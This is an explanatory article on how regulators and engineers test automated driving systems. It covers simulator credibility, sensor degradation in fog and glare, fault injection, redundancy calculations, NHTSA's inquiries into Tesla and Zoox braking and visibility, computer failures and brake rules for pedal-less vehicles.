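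The Michigan team also tested a Tesla Model 3 on the real track, using a robotic dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla ran version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which requires a supervising driver, and passed all ten cases. Ten cases are too few to show much, since a car that had a 10% chance of failing each case would still pass all of them about 35% of the time. Liu and colleagues claim only that the runs show their procedure works with a real car.

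### Which collisions could a driver have avoided?

Some collisions are unavoidable, and a test that counted them as failures would fail every car. Engineers often identify them with a reference-driver model, like the attentive human in the pedestrian example. The ADS fails if it has a collision that the model avoids, but if the model crashes too, engineers treat the collision as unavoidable.

If a car moving at 80 km/h cuts in ahead of one travelling at 100 km/h, the gap closes at about 5.6 metres per second. A reference driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs a gap of about 8.1 metres to avoid a collision. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver needs 10.9 metres. If the other car cuts in 10 metres ahead and the ADS hits it, the ADS fails when judged against the quicker driver, who would have avoided the collision, but passes when judged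 against the slower driver, who would also have crashed.

The model can also exclude cases that an ADS could handle. An ADS that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs a gap of only 4.2 metres, so a test that leaves out every cut-in closer than 8.1 metres leaves out some collisions it could have prevented. Liu and colleagues similarly discarded cases that called for harder braking than people showed in the data, but a car may be able to brake harder than its drivers usually do. An authority could ask to see the results for both kinds of case without making them a condition of approval.

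A reference model needs data on drivers. Under proposed UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should select, process and interpret this data appropriately, and may use more than one approach. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe an attempt to measure competent driving directly. Expert assessors observe a human driver and record their opinions of the driving, which researchers use to set acceptable ranges for quantities such as following distance. So far this is a proof of concept for following another car on a highway. Extending it to junctions, pedestrians and the driving habits of each European country would take much more work. The UN group's agenda for its session on 7–11 December 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, includes assessments based on the competent and careful driver.

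### When to believe a simulator

Even a large number of simulated cases won't show how a vehicle brakes in reality if the simulated tyres grip too well. The UN demand for credible tools also applies to track and road tests, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. For instance, a track test can be misleading if the dummy reflects radar differently from a human body.

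A June 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would require each manufacturer to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. An assessor could then check whether the simulated results fall within that scope. If a company has compared its simulator with reality only on dry roads at up to 60 km/h, its simulated results for wet roads are unsupported, however many there are. Under guidance that the European Commission proposed in April 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may use simulation for their own confirmatory tests but should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

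An assessor can check the simulator by choosing manoeuvres that the company did not use to tune it, running them both on a track and in the simulator, and comparing the results. The assessor should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable. Suppose that in 30 such comparisons the simulated car stops in about the right place on average, but the real car sometimes stops as much as 0.9 metres closer to the dummy pedestrian than the simulated car does. A simulated run that ends half a metre short of a pedestrian therefore does not show that the real car would stop in time. The company can improve the simulator, or count only runs that end with more than 0.9 metres to spare as safe stops.

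Simulated human behavior is harder to check than simulated braking. Liu and colleagues made each simulated driver occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, as inattentive people do. Their simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in police records. The rates are close partly because the team adjusted the rates of human error until the simulated crash types matched real crash frequencies. A match on crashes between human drivers also doesn't show how people behave around a driverless car. Some may cut in front of it more freely if they expect it to give way.

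Engineers can avoid simulating the tyres and brakes by driving a real car on an empty track among virtual traffic. Liu and colleagues did this with a Lincoln running Autoware.Universe. In one test, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. The Lincoln had right of way, but the team judged that it could have avoided the collision by acting earlier. The team bypassed perception in this test too, so it tested the car's decisions and physical response but not its sensors.

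Regulators have not yet agreed on how accurate a simulator must be. France reported on a workshop in May 2026 about virtual testing under UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists the issues that still needed agreement afterwards, including uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need. Two authorities could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same 0.9-metre discrepancy.

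### Situations that nobody has listed

Passing a thousand known scenarios is weak evidence that a car will handle unknown ones, because the known scenarios are not a random sample of what it will meet on the road. Somebody recorded or imagined each of them, and engineers have usually worked on the software until it passed. An assessor learns more from scenarios the company has never seen, so the assessor should keep some secret.

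The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard requires a company to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and it recommends looking for these scenarios by exploring real roads and running long fleet tests.

Randomised simulation also finds unexpected faults. It exposed the roundabout fault in Autoware.Universe, in which the software re-planned its path around an encroaching car, hit an error and never moved again. The Michigan team reported the fault, and the developers fixed it. But a simulator can only recombine behaviours and objects that somebody put into it, so the car will never meet a mattress on the carriageway unless somebody has modelled one. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of shortening road tests and found that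 every one had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

A large fleet keeps encountering new scenarios after launch. Suppose a robotaxi clips a ladder sticking out from the back of a parked van. Engineers recover the log, rebuild the scene in a simulator and check that the simulated car makes the same mistake. If it doesn't, the simulator is missing something that mattered, perhaps because its lidar model represents thin objects incorrectly. Once the rebuilt scene reproduces the failure, engineers define parameters such as the ladder's length and height, the light and the car's speed. They test the repaired software across the whole range of values, because the fix needs to work for more than the original ladder. They also rerun older scenarios to check that the repair hasn't caused new failures. Encounters with a flooded road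 or a school bus with its stop arm out can be added to the test set in the same way.

Regulators want some control over this process. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the amendments to the UN rules that the European Commission proposed in October 2026 include explicit feedback loops from fleet findings to corrective action and to a review of the approval. An authority could then ask whether the ladder scenario had been added to the company's test set, and whether it cast doubt on a claim the authority had already accepted. Unless the scenario also reaches a shared database, other companies may have to discover it themselves.

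### Systems that use one model from perception to decision

Liu and colleagues could test Autoware.Universe without its sensors because its perception and planning are separate programs. An end-to-end system is a single model, so testers cannot insert the true positions of objects between the two steps. Instead, the simulator has to produce camera and lidar data realistic enough for the model to respond as it would on the road, which makes the simulation's credibility harder to establish. The team suggests that new sensor-simulation software could extend its method to end-to-end systems, but the team has not yet shown this.

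Faults are also harder to trace in an end-to-end model. In one simulated run, Autoware.Universe stopped at a green light and blocked the junction. The team found that its prediction program ignored traffic signals, so it predicted that a crossing vehicle would drive through a red light. When prediction is a separate program, engineers know where to make the repair. With an end-to-end model, they might see only that the car stopped. They would probably have to retrain the model and then repeat the whole test set, because retraining can change behaviour anywhere.

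According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's October 2026 paper raises the problems of tracing causes and reproducing results with end-to-end systems. It also says these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. End-to-end systems are on the agenda for the UN group's December session.

Poor reproducibility means assessors must repeat each test more times. If a system fails a given case one time in ten, three runs have only a 27% chance of revealing the fault, and an assessor needs 29 runs for a 95% chance. Tests that measure only the car's external behavior still work on an end-to-end system. But the assessor has no separate parts to analyze, so the safety case needs more evidence from these tests, and the assessor has to run many more of them.

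## Testing what happens when sensors fail or see badly

The Michigan team gave Autoware.Universe the true position of every object, so separate tests are needed to show how the software drives when a camera fails or fog hides the road.

A sensor can fail because a cable works loose, a lens cracks or its software freezes. It can also work as designed and still detect too little because of fog, low sun, heavy rain or mud. The European Commission's 2022 regulation distinguishes "functional safety", which means protection against hazards caused by malfunctions, from "operational safety", which means protection against hazards that arise without any fault, such as a missed detection or sunlight in a camera. A company that applies for EU approval must explain how its design stays safe in both situations.

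Broken sensors and poor visibility call for different remedies. A spare camera helps when the main one breaks, but fog affects both. A broken sensor is easier to detect because it often stops sending data, whereas a camera in fog keeps sending valid images even though the fog obscures the scene.

### What degrades cameras, lidar and radar

A camera needs light and contrast. Low sun can wash out part of the picture, darkness leaves too little light, and fog makes distant objects hard to distinguish from the background. A splash of mud hides one patch of the scene. Cameras also measure distance indirectly, from an object's apparent size or from the difference between two views, so when the picture is blurred, the software can misjudge how far away an object is even if it still recognises it.

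Lidar supplies its own light, so it works well in the dark, but fog, spray and dust scatter its pulses. Some bounce straight back and look like objects close to the car. Fog also weakens the pulses on the way out and again on the way back. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength. If visibility is 100 metres, a pulse reflected by a pedestrian 50 metres away crosses 100 metres of fog in total, so the lidar receives about 5% of the light it would in clear air.

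Radar waves are a few millimetres long, far longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog and dust with little loss. Heavy rain weakens them, and wet snow on the radar's cover can block them. Radar also gives a coarser picture, in which a pedestrian may merge with a van beside them. Signs, bridges and drain covers return echoes, so engineers may filter out stationary objects, which risks filtering out a stopped car.

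A knock against a kerb or a careless repair can leave any of these sensors pointing the wrong way. An error of one degree makes an object 100 metres ahead appear about 1.75 metres from its true position, half the width of a typical lane. A car in the next lane may then appear to be partly in the driverless car's lane, or an obstacle straight ahead may appear to be off to one side.

### How a car can tell that it is seeing badly

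Complete failures are the easiest to catch. Each sensor sends data at a fixed rate, so the computer can raise an alarm when a message is late or missing. A frozen camera passes this check if it keeps sending the same picture on time, so the computer should also check that the picture changes while the car is moving.

Partial loss of a sensor's view takes more work to detect. Software can measure how sharp a camera image is, or look for a patch that stays still while the rest of the scene moves, which suggests dirt on the lens. With lidar, it can count the returns from the road surface, since the road is nearly always there. If the cameras normally detect a mapped sign at 80 metres and now detect it only at 40, their range has halved. The software can also compare sensors. If radar tracks a car for three seconds before the cameras detect it, something is probably wrong with the cameras.

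All these checks can fail. A snow-covered field gives a camera little detail even in good light, someone may have removed the sign, and comparing sensors doesn't help if they all miss the same object.

Sensor loss is dangerous when the car doesn't detect it, because the car will treat missing data as an empty road and carry on at full speed when it could have slowed down. Ideally, a car should recognise poor visibility ahead as well as around it. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, according to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). A careful driver would have slowed before reaching the smoke because they couldn't see what was in it.

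### Slowing down to match the view

A car that detects a problem can often deal with it while it keeps driving. It can wash or heat a dirty lens, and it can correct a small misalignment by comparing its sensors with one another. If that doesn't work, it can slow down. If it would then be too slow for a motorway, it can leave at the next exit and continue on local streets. Its last resort is to stop, and choosing a safe place to do so is a separate problem. EU law calls such a plan a "control strategy" and mentions a lower maximum speed as one example. Driving on under tighter limits like these is called degraded mode.

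The right speed depends on how far ahead the car can reliably detect an obstacle. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes engage and a is the rate of braking. At 29 metres per second (104 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car covers 14.5 metres during the delay and about 70 metres while braking, or about 85 metres altogether.

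Suppose fog cuts reliable detection to 50 metres. At 29 metres per second, the car would hit a stationary obstacle at about 73 km/h. To find a speed from which it could stop in time, engineers set d to 50 and solve for v:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad) = −3 + √609 ≈ 21.7 metres per second

The car must therefore slow to about 78 km/h. If the fog has also made the road wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the limit falls to about 65 km/h. If detection drops to 15 metres on a dry road, the limit is 39 km/h. A car driving that slowly on a motorway is in danger from the lorries behind it, so it would have good reason to take the next exit.

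The car also needs time to slow down. If it takes two seconds to detect that it has entered fog, it travels 58 metres before it starts to brake. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared, it then needs another 93 metres to slow to 21.7 metres per second. For about 150 metres, it is travelling too fast to stop for an obstacle at the edge of its view, which an assessor would miss by checking only the final speed.

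A safety case should also define "reliable detection", because a sensor that detects a lorry at 120 metres may detect a pedestrian in dark clothes only at 50. It should state the test object, the visibility, and the share of test runs in which the car detected the object.

### Why two sensors are not twice as safe

Many companies fit more than one sensor for each direction, so that one can take over when another fails. If two sensors fail independently, as is usually assumed, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million.

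But some failures have a shared cause. Both sensors may draw power from the same cable, run the same faulty software or get dirty from the same puddle. Engineers often allow for this with a fraction β, the share of a sensor's failures that also disable its partner. If p is the chance that one sensor fails, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If 5% of failures share a cause, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is only about 9 × 10⁻⁹. Almost entirely because of the shared causes, the pair is about 500 times more likely to fail than the simple calculation suggests. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter at an average of 20 mph spends 2.5 million hours on the road. In that time, both sensors on a car would fail about 12 times across the fleet, compared with about once every ten years if failures were independent.

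Halving each sensor's failure rate while leaving β at 5% only halves the chance of a double failure. Engineers gain more by giving the sensors separate power supplies, software and cleaning systems, or by using different types of sensor. Two cameras behind the same windscreen protect against a loose cable but not against low sun, for which β is close to 100%. A camera and a radar share far fewer causes of failure, though a coating of wet snow can still disable both.

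Undetected failures also make a backup less reliable. Suppose the same two sensors have no shared causes of failure, but a mechanic checks them only every 100 hours and the car can't detect a failure itself. The chance that both have failed by the time of a check is about one in 10,000, or an average of one in a million per hour. That is 100 times worse than if the car had detected each failure within an hour and gone for repair. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence of how quickly a car detects the loss of one sensor, even if it can drive well without it.

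### Missing an obstacle or braking for nothing

When sensor data is poor, the software must decide whether to brake for something that may not be there. The vehicle will sometimes hit a real obstacle if the software waits for more certainty, but it may be hit from behind if the software brakes at every faint signal.

In principle, the car should brake hard when

p × H(miss) > (1 − p) × H(false)

where p is the probability that the obstacle is real, H(miss) is the harm from failing to brake for it, and H(false) is the harm from braking for nothing. If hitting the obstacle would be 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever p is above 1%. Up to 99 out of 100 stops made at that threshold would be needless. With a motorcyclist close behind, a needless stop might be ten times as harmful, which would raise the threshold to about 9%. Engineers can soften this choice by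 having the car slow gently at the first faint signal, which gives its sensors time to gather more data.

Zoox recalled its software because the software braked too readily. NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024 after unexpected braking led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025). One fault could occur when the traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crossing. In the other, which involved motorcyclists, the software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision", according to a Zoox statement quoted in NHTSA's closing summary. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) notes that the March 2025 recall covered 258 vehicles. Zoox had updated all of them by November 2024.

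Zoox did not think it had a defect. Zoox (2025) reports telling NHTSA that the situations were unlikely and the consequences minor, that neither fault had recurred after 28 April 2024, and that neither had ever occurred in its driverless test robotaxis. It filed the recall anyway, partly because of NHTSA's position. NHTSA had the better argument. In its closing summary, it counted four collisions to which Zoox's vehicles had contributed, three of them with injuries, which is a lot for such a small fleet. The people most at risk were also riding behind the car and had not chosen to use it.

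Two months later, Zoox issued another recall for the opposite error. A vehicle that was stopped or barely moving could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A company can have both problems at once, so when it reports that an update has reduced needless braking, a regulator should ask for the number of missed obstacles before and after the update.

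On 2 July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, and the agency identified no collisions (The Brake Report, *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe*). Reported incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. But drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator (NHTSA, 2026). Nobody could do that in a driverless car, so the same fault might be considerably more dangerous.

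Adding a sensor still leaves a trade-off between missing obstacles and braking for nothing, because the software has to act when its sensors disagree. Suppose two sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and each raise a false alarm on one empty stretch of road in 1,000, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it will miss only one obstacle in a million but brake for nothing nearly twice as often as with one sensor. Requiring both sensors to agree would almost eliminate false braking, but the car would miss nearly twice as many obstacles as with one sensor. With three such sensors and a majority vote, both error rates fall to about three in a million, as long as all three sensors' errors are independent.

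Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has used an argument of this kind against radar. When Tesla switched it off, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. That can be true of a poor radar on a clear day, but it is much less convincing in fog, where cameras lose range and radar loses very little. Needless braking also continued after Tesla removed radar. According to NHTSA, some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data matched the switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. But complaints also rose with publicity, so their number is weak evidence either way.

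### Breaking sensors on purpose

Engineers use fault injection, which means causing failures deliberately, because they can't wait for a camera to fail just as a pedestrian steps into the road.

Engineers start with a list of faults from the design and repair records: a sensor that goes dead, freezes, sends its data late, adds noise or points the wrong way. They can create some of these physically by unplugging a cable, smearing mud on a lens or tilting a bracket. They can also alter the data on its way from the sensor to the computer, which makes it easier to repeat exactly the same fault. Or they can run the whole test in a simulator. They can test fog and glare, which aren't faults, in much the same way, with a fog chamber, a bright lamp or altered images.

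Each method has limits. Putting mud on a real lens tests the whole chain, including the washer, but the test is hard to repeat exactly because no two smears are alike. Engineers can easily add artificial fog to thousands of recorded images, but the recorded scene doesn't change when the car brakes or steers. The test can show that the software lost the pedestrian at 30 metres, but not whether the car would already have slowed down by then. The software may also do better in the test than on the road if the artificial fog only makes the picture greyer, because real fog also spreads the glare of headlights.

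The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. A camera that freezes on an empty street may cause no trouble, but if it freezes half a second before a pedestrian appears from behind a van, the computer has only the other sensors to rely on and very little time to detect that the image is old. Engineers should therefore inject each fault at many different moments, including the worst ones they can think of.

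Testing every combination of 12 sensors, eight kinds of fault, four levels of severity and the 14 basic driving tasks from the Michigan trial would take 5,376 tests, even without varying the timing. Because one cause can make several sensors fail at once, engineers also need to disable sensors together, and 12 sensors form 66 pairs. They can run most of these cases in simulation and repeat the most dangerous ones on a track.

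For each run, testers record when the fault began and when the car detected it, began to respond and reached a safe speed. They also need runs without any fault, because a detector that raises an alarm constantly would catch every failure but make the service useless.

Suppose engineers cover a quarter of a camera's lens with mud in 200 runs, and the car detects the problem in 188 of them (94%). The assessor should look first at the other 12. If the car still stopped for the dummy pedestrian in all 12, perhaps because its lidar had a clear view, the missed mud was less serious, though the car was driving without a backup. If it hit the dummy in three of them, the company has to fix the fault or show that mud like this will hardly ever occur. Even if the car passed 300 out of 300 runs, its failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as about 1%.

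Fault injection also works on end-to-end systems, since engineers can still cover the cameras.

### NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system, detects poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began moving away from radar in 2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras were working badly and warn the driver.

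NHTSA began its review of Tesla's FSD software with four crashes and has now identified nine, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's records include more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

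Tesla began work on an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. It estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes Tesla may have left others unreported.

On 18 March 2026, the agency moved the inquiry to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. It is also examining six more recent incidents. On 2 July, the day it closed the inquiry into needless braking, it sent Tesla a long list of questions (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency asks for every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and for any effect those updates had on missed detections. It also asks about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves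 Us" and whether several public claims are accurate, including a Tesla post that FSD Supervised "can drive in whiteout conditions".

Tesla had to answer most of the questions by 12 August, but NHTSA gave it until 23 September to answer eight of them, including those about false braking and the radar document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an overview written after a crash on 13 October, lists no recall or other outcome from the visibility inquiry.

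The findings apply only partly to driverless vehicles. The alleged defect is a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, and much of the July letter concerns alerts, attention and where drivers put their hands. The agency asks, for example, why Tesla changed a visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driverless car has nobody to warn, so it would have to slow down or stop by itself. Supervising drivers also prevent some crashes, so nine crashes may represent many more occasions when the cameras could not see the road.

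NHTSA's questions about sensing are more widely useful. The agency asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, how long it takes to recognise that its view is poor, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. A regulator could ask a robotaxi company the same questions, and use the detection distances in the stopping formula to check the car's speed limits in fog.

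Tesla's driverless robotaxis also rely on cameras, as Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* notes, so evidence that FSD's cameras miss vehicles in glare should prompt tests of the robotaxis in the same conditions. That evidence does not establish how the robotaxis perform, because their software and operating limits may differ from FSD's. The FSD crashes are weak evidence of how often a fleet that also uses lidar and radar would be unable to see the road. Its regulator would have to examine the weaknesses those sensors share.

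## Testing what happens when computers, brakes or power fail

A car's checks on its own sensors run on its computers, which can also fail. So can the brakes and the power supply.

### How a driving computer goes wrong

A program may crash, so engineers add a watchdog, a separate timer that the program has to reset many times a second. If the resets stop, the watchdog restarts the program. A car travelling at 29 metres per second (104 km/h) covers 87 metres during a three-second restart.

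A program can also keep running but produce its results late, perhaps because a crowded junction gives it more objects to process. At 29 metres per second, a 200-millisecond delay adds 5.8 metres of travel before the brakes engage. A car that would otherwise stop just short of an obstacle 85 metres ahead would hit it at about 29 km/h.

Processors often slow down when they overheat, so a car that has stood in the Phoenix sun may react later than it did in its tests. A watchdog doesn't catch this delay because the program is still running, so the ADS should also check how old each sensor reading is by the time it sends a brake command.

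Silent data corruption is hard to detect because the computer raises no alarm. A failing chip or a particle of cosmic radiation changes a number in memory, and the computer keeps using the wrong number. Power loss is easier to detect, but it can stop every computer on the same supply at once. A faulty software update can also stop the main computer and the backup if the company installs it on both together. Updating one computer first is safer if the company has tested the old and new versions together.

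### Why the car can't just switch off

When a driver-assistance system detects a fault, it can sound a chime, switch off and let the person at the wheel drive. A driverless car that switched off at 104 km/h would keep rolling with nobody steering. If it instead brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it takes 14.5 seconds and about 210 metres to stop. Throughout that time it needs working steering, brakes and power, and a computer to control them.

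One solution is to fit two full computers, either of which can drive the car. If one fails, the other can finish the trip or at least take the car somewhere sensible. If both are running but disagree, comparing them shows that one is wrong but not which, so each computer needs good self-checks. If both run the same software, they will also share its bugs.

A cheaper design pairs the main computer with a simpler one that can only stop the car. The simpler program is easier to test thoroughly, and if a separate team writes it, it is less likely to share the main program's bugs. But the simpler computer may have a much poorer view of the road. If it follows the last path that the main computer planned, it could drive the car into a lorry that has since moved into that path. The car also has to stop whenever the main computer fails, even in a tunnel, where a second full computer could have driven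 it out.

With three computers, the car can use the output that at least two of them agree on. Of these designs, this one protects best against silent corruption, because the other two computers outvote a faulty one even if its own checks find nothing. It also costs the most and produces the most heat. If each computer has a small chance p of failing in an hour, the chance that at least two of the three fail is about 3p², compared with p² for both computers in a pair. Voting is therefore worth the expense mainly when a computer's checks on itself are unreliable. It doesn't protect against a bug that all three share.

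A backup computer, like a spare sensor, is less reliable if its failures go undetected. Suppose each computer fails once in 10,000 hours and each car tests its backup only every 300 hours. In a fleet that drives 2.5 million hours a quarter, about four cars a quarter would lose their main computer after the backup had already failed. Testing every ten hours would cut that to about one car every two years.

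### How quickly the backup must take over

ISO 26262, the international standard on hazards from malfunctioning vehicle electronics, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds.

Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.8 metres on each side. A computer fault turns the wheels slightly, and the car accelerates sideways at 2 metres per second squared. After t seconds it has drifted t² metres, so it reaches the edge of its lane in about 0.9 seconds.

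A backup that takes over after 0.9 seconds is too late, because the car is already moving sideways at 1.8 metres per second. If the backup steers back just as hard, the car drifts the same distance again before it straightens. The total drift is 2t² metres, where t is the number of seconds before the backup takes over, so the backup has to take over within about 0.63 seconds to keep the car in its lane. Detecting the fault, switching computers and correcting the path all have to fit into that time.

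The interval also depends on the traffic. A frozen speed command may do no harm for several seconds on an empty road, but it could cause a crash in less than a second behind a lorry that is braking hard. An assessor should ask which situation the company used to calculate the interval.

### What the hardware targets leave out

ISO 26262 grades hazards by how badly they could injure people, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it. The grades, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), run from A to D, with D the strictest. A fault in a driverless car may get a higher grade than the same fault in an ordinary car because there is no driver to regain control.

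The ASIL D target is for random hardware failures to cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). For ASIL B and C, the target is less than once in 10 million hours. ASIL D also has a target that limits faults leading directly to the hazard to 1% of the failure rate of the safety-related parts. Faults that stay hidden until a second fault occurs may make up at most 10% of the remaining failure rate.

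For a fleet driving 2.5 million hours a quarter, the ASIL D target allows about one such failure every ten years for each hazard. This demanding target covers only random hardware failures, and engineers calculate a system's failure rate from the expected failure rates of its parts.

ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software because a bug is there from the start and causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise, whereas a chip can wear out with age. It instead requires disciplined development and testing. Learned components fit the standard even less well than other software. If a neural network misses a pedestrian although nothing has malfunctioned, the hazard comes under ISO 21448.

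If the driving software crashes once in 10,000 hours, it fails 10,000 times as often as hardware that just meets the ASIL D target. A company's statement that its computer is "ASIL D" is therefore useful evidence about the computer but very little evidence about how the car drives.

### Flipping bits on purpose

Researchers often inject computer faults by flipping bits (changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse) while the software runs.

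In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) used real embedded computers to drive a simulated car, a setup called hardware-in-the-loop. They flipped one, three or five bits in the perception, planning or control software. Control errors did the most harm, because they go straight to the steering and brakes, and perception errors did the least.

The researchers also measured the effect of missing camera frames, counting a frame that arrives too late as lost. In their hand-built tests, the car completed 97% of overtaking runs when 1% of frames were missing, but only 55% when 10% were missing. When it was following another vehicle, it still completed 94% of runs at the 10% level. A company that tested delays only in steady traffic would therefore overestimate how well its car handles them. The figures cover only completed manoeuvres, so they don't show how many failed runs ended in a crash.

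The main purpose of *FaultGene* is to have a language model write such tests. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that this cuts preparation for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. Each run still takes 12 minutes, so a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 fault types would take 203 hours instead of 440. The generated tests were milder in one important case. With 10% of frames missing, the car completed 62% of overtaking runs, compared with 55% in the hand-built tests. An assessor could use generated tests to cover more faults but should check the most dangerous cases by hand.

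In an earlier experiment, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in the neural network of OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system, and ran it in a driving simulator (*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*). No run ended in an accident when they chose the bits at random. When they searched for the most damaging bits and flipped them at a dangerous moment, 85.5% of 400 runs ended in an accident. The choice of bits mattered much more than the timing, since damaging bits flipped at random moments still caused accidents in 80.5% of runs.

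Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 53 billion possible two-bit flips in a system like this. If one in 10,000 of them were dangerous, testing 400 at random would have only a 4% chance of including a dangerous one. Finding no harm from a few hundred random faults is therefore weak evidence of safety.

The 85.5% figure doesn't measure how often radiation would cause a crash, because radiation strikes at random. Zhao and colleagues flipped two bits because standard error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. That memory still detects double errors, so a well-designed driverless car could switch to its backup as soon as one was detected, but the simulated car kept driving.

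The two experiments also involve different kinds of error. Yuan and Kurdahi flipped bits in registers, which hold numbers briefly during a calculation, so a wrong result may last only until the next camera frame. Zhao and colleagues changed the stored network itself, and the error affected every frame that followed. A computer can detect such a change by regularly recalculating a checksum, a short number derived from the whole stored network, and comparing it with the original. It would have to do so quickly, because in the runs where the flipped bits steered the car to the right, the car reached a hazardous state after 1.3 seconds on average.

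### Brakes without a foot

In most cars, the brake pedal pushes fluid through two separate circuits, often with one front and one rear wheel on each. If one circuit leaks, the other still provides about half the braking. If the power assistance fails, the driver can press harder.

The US brake standard requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres when everything works, and within 168 metres when one circuit has failed. A driver would feel the weaker braking and keep further back, but an ADS has to measure the loss and slow down. If its remaining brakes only just met the 168-metre limit, it would have to slow to about 63 km/h to stop within 70 metres.

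In a car without a brake pedal, an electric actuator applies the brakes instead of a driver's foot. Some designs also eliminate the brake fluid. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2024) describes an amendment to the UN rules on car brakes for systems that use stored electrical energy both to carry the command and to apply the brakes. Such a car loses its normal brakes if all electrical power fails, so it needs two power supplies, wired so that one short circuit can't disable both.

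A stop takes little energy. A computer that draws 500 watts uses about 2 watt-hours during a 15-second stop, though it would use about 83 watt-hours on a ten-minute drive to a safer place. Peak current is a bigger problem, because the brakes and steering may draw heavily at once. An old, cold backup battery may hold enough energy but deliver it too slowly. A useful test would disconnect the main supply under those conditions and then command a hard stop on a bend.

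The last backup might be a second actuator with its own power supply, the pump in the stability-control system, the electric parking brake, or the drive motor working as a generator. These vary widely in strength. If the parking brake slows the car at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs about 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h, compared with 14 metres on full brakes. The motor may provide little braking when the battery is full and can't absorb the energy.

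Faults elsewhere in the car can also make working brakes unsafe. In July 2026 the United Kingdom proposed a rule change after a collision in which a tyre failed and the anti-lock braking system then acted unsafely. The change would require manufacturers to include faults in connected systems when they analyse how the brakes can fail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2026). The UN working party adopted an amended version in September, and the full forum is due to vote on it in March 2027.

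### New rules for cars without brake pedals

NHTSA's June 2026 proposal to drop the brake pedal applies only to vehicles that no human will ever drive. NHTSA says vehicles that have an ADS but keep manual controls would still have to meet all existing requirements.

Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a proposed standard in which a "service brake control" would replace the brake pedal. In driverless vehicles, this is the part that turns an electronic command into braking force. A system aboard the car would have to control the brakes, so a maker couldn't rely solely on commands sent from outside. One argument for removing the pedal is that passengers might press it, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the automated driving system.

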